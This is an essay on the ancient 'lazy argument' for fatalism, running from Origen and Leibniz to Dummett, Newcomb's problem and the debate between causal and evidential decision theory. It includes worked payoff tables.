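Alexander's claim that rejecting determinism is harmless if determinism is true is also doubtful. He reasons that people in such a world do what they were always going to do, whatever they believe. But their beliefs may be among the causes of what they do. Hildebrandt makes a similar point about the case Alexander leaves out, in which determinism is true and people believe it. They may still become lazy, and then it would have been better if they had not believed it. This gives Alexander another reason against the belief, but it also means he has to consider its good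 effects, such as the calm that the Stoics expected from wanting only what actually happens. Which belief is safer depends on how each affects people's behaviour and happiness, and Alexander offers no evidence about that.

### Origen on prophecy

Origen discusses the lazy argument while answering a charge about prophecy. Celsus had argued that if Jesus was a god and predicted that his disciples would betray him, the prediction had to come true, so Jesus made them traitors. Origen replies that Jesus could predict the betrayal because it was going to happen. The prediction did not cause the betrayal, which would have happened even if nobody had predicted it.

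Origen cites a psalm that he reads as Christ's words about Judas to show that Judas could have acted otherwise. The psalm condemns the traitor because he "remembered not to show mercy", which implies that he could have shown it. Origen reasons the same way about the oracle's warning to Laius.

Origen then distinguishes two meanings of Celsus's claim that a prediction must "by all means" come true. He rejects the claim if it means that the event is necessary, but accepts it if it means only that the event will happen, since something that will happen may still be able not to happen.

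Carneades also separated truth from necessity, but he thought gods could foresee only what existing causes made necessary. Origen allows foreknowledge of free actions. He says Jesus foresaw the betrayal by seeing Judas's evil disposition, greed and weak sense of duty. These look like the kind of causes Carneades said a prophet would need. If they were enough to make the prediction certain, a Stoic could say that Judas's character settled what he would do, as the cylinder's shape makes it roll. If they were not, Origen still has to explain how Jesus could be certain.

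### The motive to act

Hildebrandt mentions Robert Lockie's *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018) as another modern defence of a version of the lazy argument, besides Brennan's. Soto thinks that Chrysippus refutes the argument as an objection to Stoic determinism but misses the real question, which is why people who believe that everything is settled should feel moved to act. Co-fatedness shows that actions have effects, but about motivation Chrysippus says only that wanting and trying are fated too, which Soto finds circular and disappointing.

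Other scholars are less critical. Soto reports that Marcelo Boeri and Ricardo Salles think the reply may not convince someone who already believes that our actions cannot be fated, but that it undermines the claim that effort is pointless. Bobzien thinks it was enough for Chrysippus that the action is under the agent's control and plausibly necessary for the result.

Soto is right that Chrysippus does not explain where motivation comes from. But the lazy argument starts with a patient who already wants to recover, and it is supposed to show that her wish gives her no reason to call a doctor. If calling one may cure her, her wish is still a reason to call. Persuading someone who did not care about recovering would take a different kind of argument, whether or not he believed in fate.

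### Leibniz's "lazy reason"

The German philosopher G. W. Leibniz discussed the argument in the preface to his *Theodicy* (1710), where he called it *la raison paresseuse*, the "lazy reason". In his version, if the future is necessary, then what must happen will happen no matter what I do.

Leibniz gives essentially the same answer as Chrysippus. He denies that the event happens whatever one does, and says that "it will happen because one does what leads thereto", and that if the event is written in advance, its cause is too.

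Leibniz also explains why the argument appeals to people. He says it encourages them to care about nothing and follow whatever pleasure attracts them at the moment, and that they use the supposed necessity of fate to excuse their vices. Alexander had also expected people to choose ease, but he treated this as a reason to reject determinism, whereas Leibniz blames the people who misuse it.

Carneades argued that if the connection between causes and effects covers everything, nothing is in our power. Leibniz argues that this connection overturns any doctrine of necessity that would discourage effort, because effort could achieve nothing if effects did not depend on their causes. This explains why a patient should call a doctor, but it does not answer Carneades, who would still ask whether she could have done otherwise.

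## The same reasoning in decision theory: determined and predicted choices

The lazy argument was popular in London during the Second World War bombing. When the siren sounded, some people argued that there was no point in going to a shelter. They reasoned that either a bomb was going to kill you or it was not. If it was, your precautions would fail, and if it was not, they would be unnecessary. People applied this even to single bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or did not.

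The philosopher Michael Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, calls this the standard argument for fatalism. He does not mention its ancient name or Chrysippus. Buller's *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) identifies the standard argument with the one that Cicero said the Greeks called idle.

### Dummett on precautions

The air-raid argument does not use the idea of fate, so it is closest to Cicero's version based on eternal truth. Dummett thinks giving up bivalence, as Epicurus did, does little to answer it. The fatalist can start instead from the claim that "you will be killed in this raid" is either going to become true or going to become false, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

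Dummett places the mistake later in the argument. The fatalist says that if you are going to survive, you will survive even if you take no precautions. Dummett grants this because it is correct on some uses of "if". In elementary logic, for example, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. Suppose a woman will go to the shelter and survive because of it. "If she takes no precautions, she will survive" is true in this sense because she will survive. But "if she takes no precautions, she will die" is also true, because she will take precautions. The fatalist's statement is therefore compatible with the statement that gives her a reason to go, so it cannot show that going is unnecessary.

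The two statements do conflict if "if" is read in a stronger sense, but then the fatalist's first step fails, just as P1 fails when "whether or not" is read in its strong sense. Dummett prefers to answer the argument on the weak reading because the stronger "if" is notoriously hard to explain.

This refutes the fatalist but does not show which precautions work. If the woman also carries a lucky coin, "if she does not carry the coin, she will die" is true in the weak sense too. To work out that the shelter protects her and the coin does not, she has to consider what would happen without each of them, which requires a stronger "if". Much of modern decision theory is a dispute about which stronger "if" to use.

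### The patient's choice in numbers

Dominance reasoning means choosing an option because it does better than the alternative in every possible state of the world. The lazy argument takes this form when calling a doctor has a cost. Suppose that recovery is worth 100 to a patient and the doctor costs her 5.

| | Fated to recover | Fated not to recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Call** | 95 | −5 |
| **Do not call** | 100 | 0 |

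Not calling is better by 5 in each column. But if her chance of recovery is 0.8 with the doctor and 0.3 without him, calling is worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 on average, and not calling is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30.

The two results differ because the table leaves out how the call affects her chance of being in each column. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, explain that dominance reasoning is unreliable when the probability of a state depends on the act. A patient who compares 95 with 100 assumes P1 in its strong sense, that she would be in the "fated to recover" column whether or not she calls.

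She can avoid the mistake by choosing states that the call does not affect. Suppose that the doctor never makes anyone worse, so everyone who would recover without him would also recover with him. The same chances then give three kinds of patient:

| | Would recover either way (0.3) | Would recover only with a doctor (0.5) | Would not recover either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call** | 95 | 95 | −5 |
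| **Do not call** | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Neither option is now better in every column, and the averages are again 75 and 30. Which kind of patient she is may have been fated long before she fell ill, and calling will not change that. But if she is one of those who would recover only with a doctor, calling is worth 95 more than staying in bed. For these patients, recovery is co-fated with the call. The lazy argument is sound only for someone who knows she is not one of them, because calling would only lose her the fee.

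### Newcomb's problem

An act may help to bring a state about, or it may only be evidence that the state obtains. Calling a doctor helps to cause recovery and is therefore also evidence of it. Robert Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced philosophers to a puzzle, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which an act is evidence of a state that it does not help to cause.

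You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never been wrong, as far as you know. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), it is right 99% of the time.

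| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take two boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On average, people who take one box receive 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take two receive 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Yet whatever the predictor expected, taking two boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

By the time *Scientific American* (1974) returned to the puzzle, many readers had written in to object that dominance reasoning requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that the states in this puzzle are not. Schmidtz and Wright show that one can instead label the table's columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Neither option then dominates, and taking one box looks better. But once the prediction has been made, your choice determines whether it is right, so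 these columns depend causally on the act. Redrawing the table therefore does not settle whether probabilistic or causal dependence is the kind that matters.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats each act as evidence about which outcomes are likely, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent does it. Sjölander (2026) writes this quantity as E(U|A=a) in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. The theory recommends taking one box, and with these prizes it would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

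Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. Sjölander writes the quantity it maximises as E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a without changing its earlier causes. Such an intervention would not change what is in the box. If q is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so the theory recommends taking both. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* says that causal decision theory accepts dominance reasoning provided the choice cannot causally affect the state.

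Nozick supported the causal condition with a case that Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease is genetically linked to a liking for academic work. Joe would rather be an academic, but a career in athletics would be evidence that Tom is his father. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose athletics for that reason, since Joe cannot change who his father is.

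Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory gives the same answer as Nozick in cases like Joe's but still recommends taking one box. Under this theory, you choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure wherever it is run. The predictor contains an accurate model of that procedure, so you and the model are like two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. If you imagine your procedure giving the answer "two boxes", you must also imagine the model giving that answer and the box being empty. Stu's disease contains no model of Joe's reasoning, so Joe can become an academic.

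Yudkowsky and Soares defend this distinction by asking what a causal decision theorist would agree to in advance. Before the prediction, she would commit to taking one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill it. She would have no such reason to commit to avoiding an act that is only a symptom of a disease. Causal decision theorists can accept this and still say that once the predictor has left, taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000. On their view, Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for what they will choose, however they arrive at the choice. Sjölander reports that decades of debate have not produced a consensus.

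### Does taking both boxes repeat the lazy argument?

Tad Brennan compares the lazy argument to Newcomb's problem in *The Stoic Life*. Bailly explains in *CLAS 196/PHIL 196*, a set of lecture notes on the book, that fate corresponds to the predictor, laziness to taking the extra $1,000, and effort to giving it up. Whatever is fated, you get more by not trying. Brennan concludes that laziness would be rational if the Stoics were right about fate, and that they must be wrong, because laziness is crazy.

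The comparison fails because calling a doctor helps cause recovery, whereas leaving the $1,000 behind does not help put a million in the box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, but it also recommends calling the doctor, by 75 to 30. Someone can therefore consistently take both boxes and reject the lazy argument.

Brennan also compares co-fated events to the planets' orbits that a rocket crosses on its way into the sun. The passengers gain nothing by learning that they are fated to cross Venus's orbit first, but the example stipulates that nothing they do will make a difference. The patient has no reason to think she is in the same position.

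Still, the case for taking both boxes has the form of the lazy argument. If the million is in the box, it is there whether or not you take the $1,000. If it is not in the box, it is missing whether or not you take the $1,000. Since it is either there or not, leaving the $1,000 is pointless. A causal decision theorist holds that these premises are true even in the strong sense, because the million would still have been there if you had taken both boxes.

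Chrysippus's patient would go untreated if she didn't call the doctor, but in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes doesn't affect whatever put the million in the box. On Salles's definition, a co-fated outcome has to happen because of the act, so the million is not co-fated with taking one box. Your choice and the contents of the box may both result from your earlier character, but that does not make one the cause of the other. Chrysippus's reply alone therefore gives no reason to take one box.

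A defender of taking one box must also claim that it can make sense to act for the sake of something the act does not cause. Gary Drescher makes this claim in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He traces both fatalism and two-boxing to the same false intuition, that there is no point in acting for the sake of what one cannot change, though he does not mention the ancient argument. He begins with an agent in a computer program that moves toward fruit rather than off a cliff. The program fixes the move in advance, but the agent still gets the fruit by working out what each move would lead to. Chrysippus could have agreed with this, but the agent's move causes it to get the fruit, whereas choosing one box does not cause the million to be there. To extend the point to such choices, Drescher relies on his intuitions about particular cases, and he acknowledges that he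 has not presented a theory of what "would be" the case if one acted differently.

Five years before Nozick's paper, Dummett defended acting for the sake of the past. He imagines a chief who dances to make the young men of his tribe brave on a lion hunt. The men travel for two days, hunt for two and return for two, and the chief dances for all six days. When chiefs stopped after four days, the men turned out to have been cowardly. An observer objects that by the fifth day the men have already been either brave or cowardly, so the last two days of dancing are either superfluous or fruitless. Dummett points out that this is the fatalist's argument in the past tense, and that the chief can give the same reply to it.

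Dummett then looks for a real difference between past and future. Someone could tell the chief that the men had been cowardly and challenge him to dance anyway. If he danced and the report was accurate, that would count against his belief that dancing goes with bravery. Dummett concludes that the chief cannot believe all at once that his dancing makes earlier bravery more probable, that he can dance whenever he chooses, and that he can find out what the men did independently of whether he intends to dance. Most people would give up one of the first two beliefs, but Dummett knows of no argument that would force the chief to do so.

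In Newcomb's problem, you choose without seeing whether the predictor put $1 million in the closed box. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if the closed one became transparent. Drescher discusses a variant in which that box is transparent from the start, and the predictor fills it only for people who would leave the $1,000 even if they saw the million. He would still take only that box.

William Lane Craig applies Newcomb's problem to God's foreknowledge in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987). He defends taking one box and thinks this supports the view, close to Origen's, that God's knowledge depends on the future events he foresees.

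### A bet on the distant past

Newcomb's problem requires an extraordinary predictor, so a causal decision theorist might dismiss it as science fiction. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of a paper he published in 2014, gives an example that requires only determinism. Suzie believes that she chooses freely and that the past and the laws of nature determine her choice. She must take one of two bets on the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determined that she would now take Bet 2.

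| | The past determined Bet 2 | The past did not determine Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 in each column, and Suzie cannot affect what happened in 10 million BC, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But she knows before she chooses that if she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, and she loses $1. She also knows that if she takes Bet 2, the past did determine it, and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false because it recommends a certain loss over a certain gain. Evidential decision theory recommends Bet 2.

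Ahmed does not mention the lazy argument, but Suzie's case for Bet 1 has the same form. As in Newcomb's problem, Chrysippus's reply does not answer it, because her bet does not cause the past. Her bet is tied more closely to the past than a choice in Newcomb's problem is to the prediction. A predictor may make a mistake, but if determinism is true, Suzie cannot win or lose $10 unless a law of nature is broken.

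Causal decision theory takes those outcomes into account because of how its defenders usually understand "what would happen if". On David Lewis's account, if Suzie had chosen differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before her choice, and then a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws. So if she is in fact going to take Bet 2, the theory counts the $10 she would have won after such a miracle in favor of Bet 1. Ahmed says taking Bet 1 amounts to betting against the laws of nature.

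Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, whereas many thoughtful people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This evidence is informal. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, shares Ahmed's intuition about a related bet on the laws of nature, but not about the bet on the past. He objects to Ahmed's first description of the proposition, which is that the past *causes* the person to lower her hand, the signal for Bet 2. That implies that she will lower it, so she may have some control over whether the proposition is true. Ahmed's more exact wording avoids this problem by referring only to the ancient state of the world and what the actual laws imply about it.

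Another reply is to dismiss the $10 win and the $10 loss as impossible, which leaves Suzie to choose between losing $1 and winning $1. Ahmed answers that causal decision theory, as it stands, must give weight to all four outcomes. Some of its defenders have since modified it to let a person ignore states that rule out the act she is considering.

One could also argue that Suzie is not free if determinism is true, so decision theory does not apply to her choice. Ahmed responds with a version in which the laws only make outcomes probable. Suppose some past state is 20% likely if she takes the first bet and 80% likely if she takes the second. The first bet wins $3 if that state obtained and loses $1 if it did not, while the second wins $1 or loses $3. Causal decision theory recommends the first bet because it is $2 better either way, but that bet loses 20 cents on average while the second gains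 20 cents.

On a more radical defence, Suzie's act does influence the past. Some philosophers define a cause as anything an agent can use to control something else, and by that standard her choice may count as a cause of the ancient state. Causal decision theory would then recommend Bet 2. Ahmed objects that on this view every determined action would affect the distant past, and doubts that a theory with this result is about causation at all.

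In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains why determinism poses a difficulty for causal decision theory. The theory evaluates a person's options by holding fixed whatever she cannot control, including the past and the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together settle her choice, so she cannot consistently hold both fixed and imagine choosing differently.

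Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two repairs for bets on the laws. One allows "impossible worlds" into the theory, so that a person can suppose she acts differently without supposing different laws. The other describes the bet so that it always refers to the actual laws, even when she imagines a world where they fail. Other defenders argue that what would happen if she chose differently depends on the context in which one asks, and that the classic theory ignored this.

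Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* asks whether repairs of this kind can succeed. Suppose you are confident that a deterministic theory is true and care only about speaking the truth. If someone asks whether the theory is true, you should presumably say yes. Causal decision theorists also want to take both boxes in every problem like Newcomb's, including one where the contents of the boxes depend on whether the same theory is true. Elga argues that no single way of working out what would happen if you acted differently gives both answers. One response is that the laws act as a kind of predictor, and that your probabilities can shift as you lean towards either choice. Elga's proof assumes that a causal decision theorist approaches both problems with the same probabilities, but on this response they need not.
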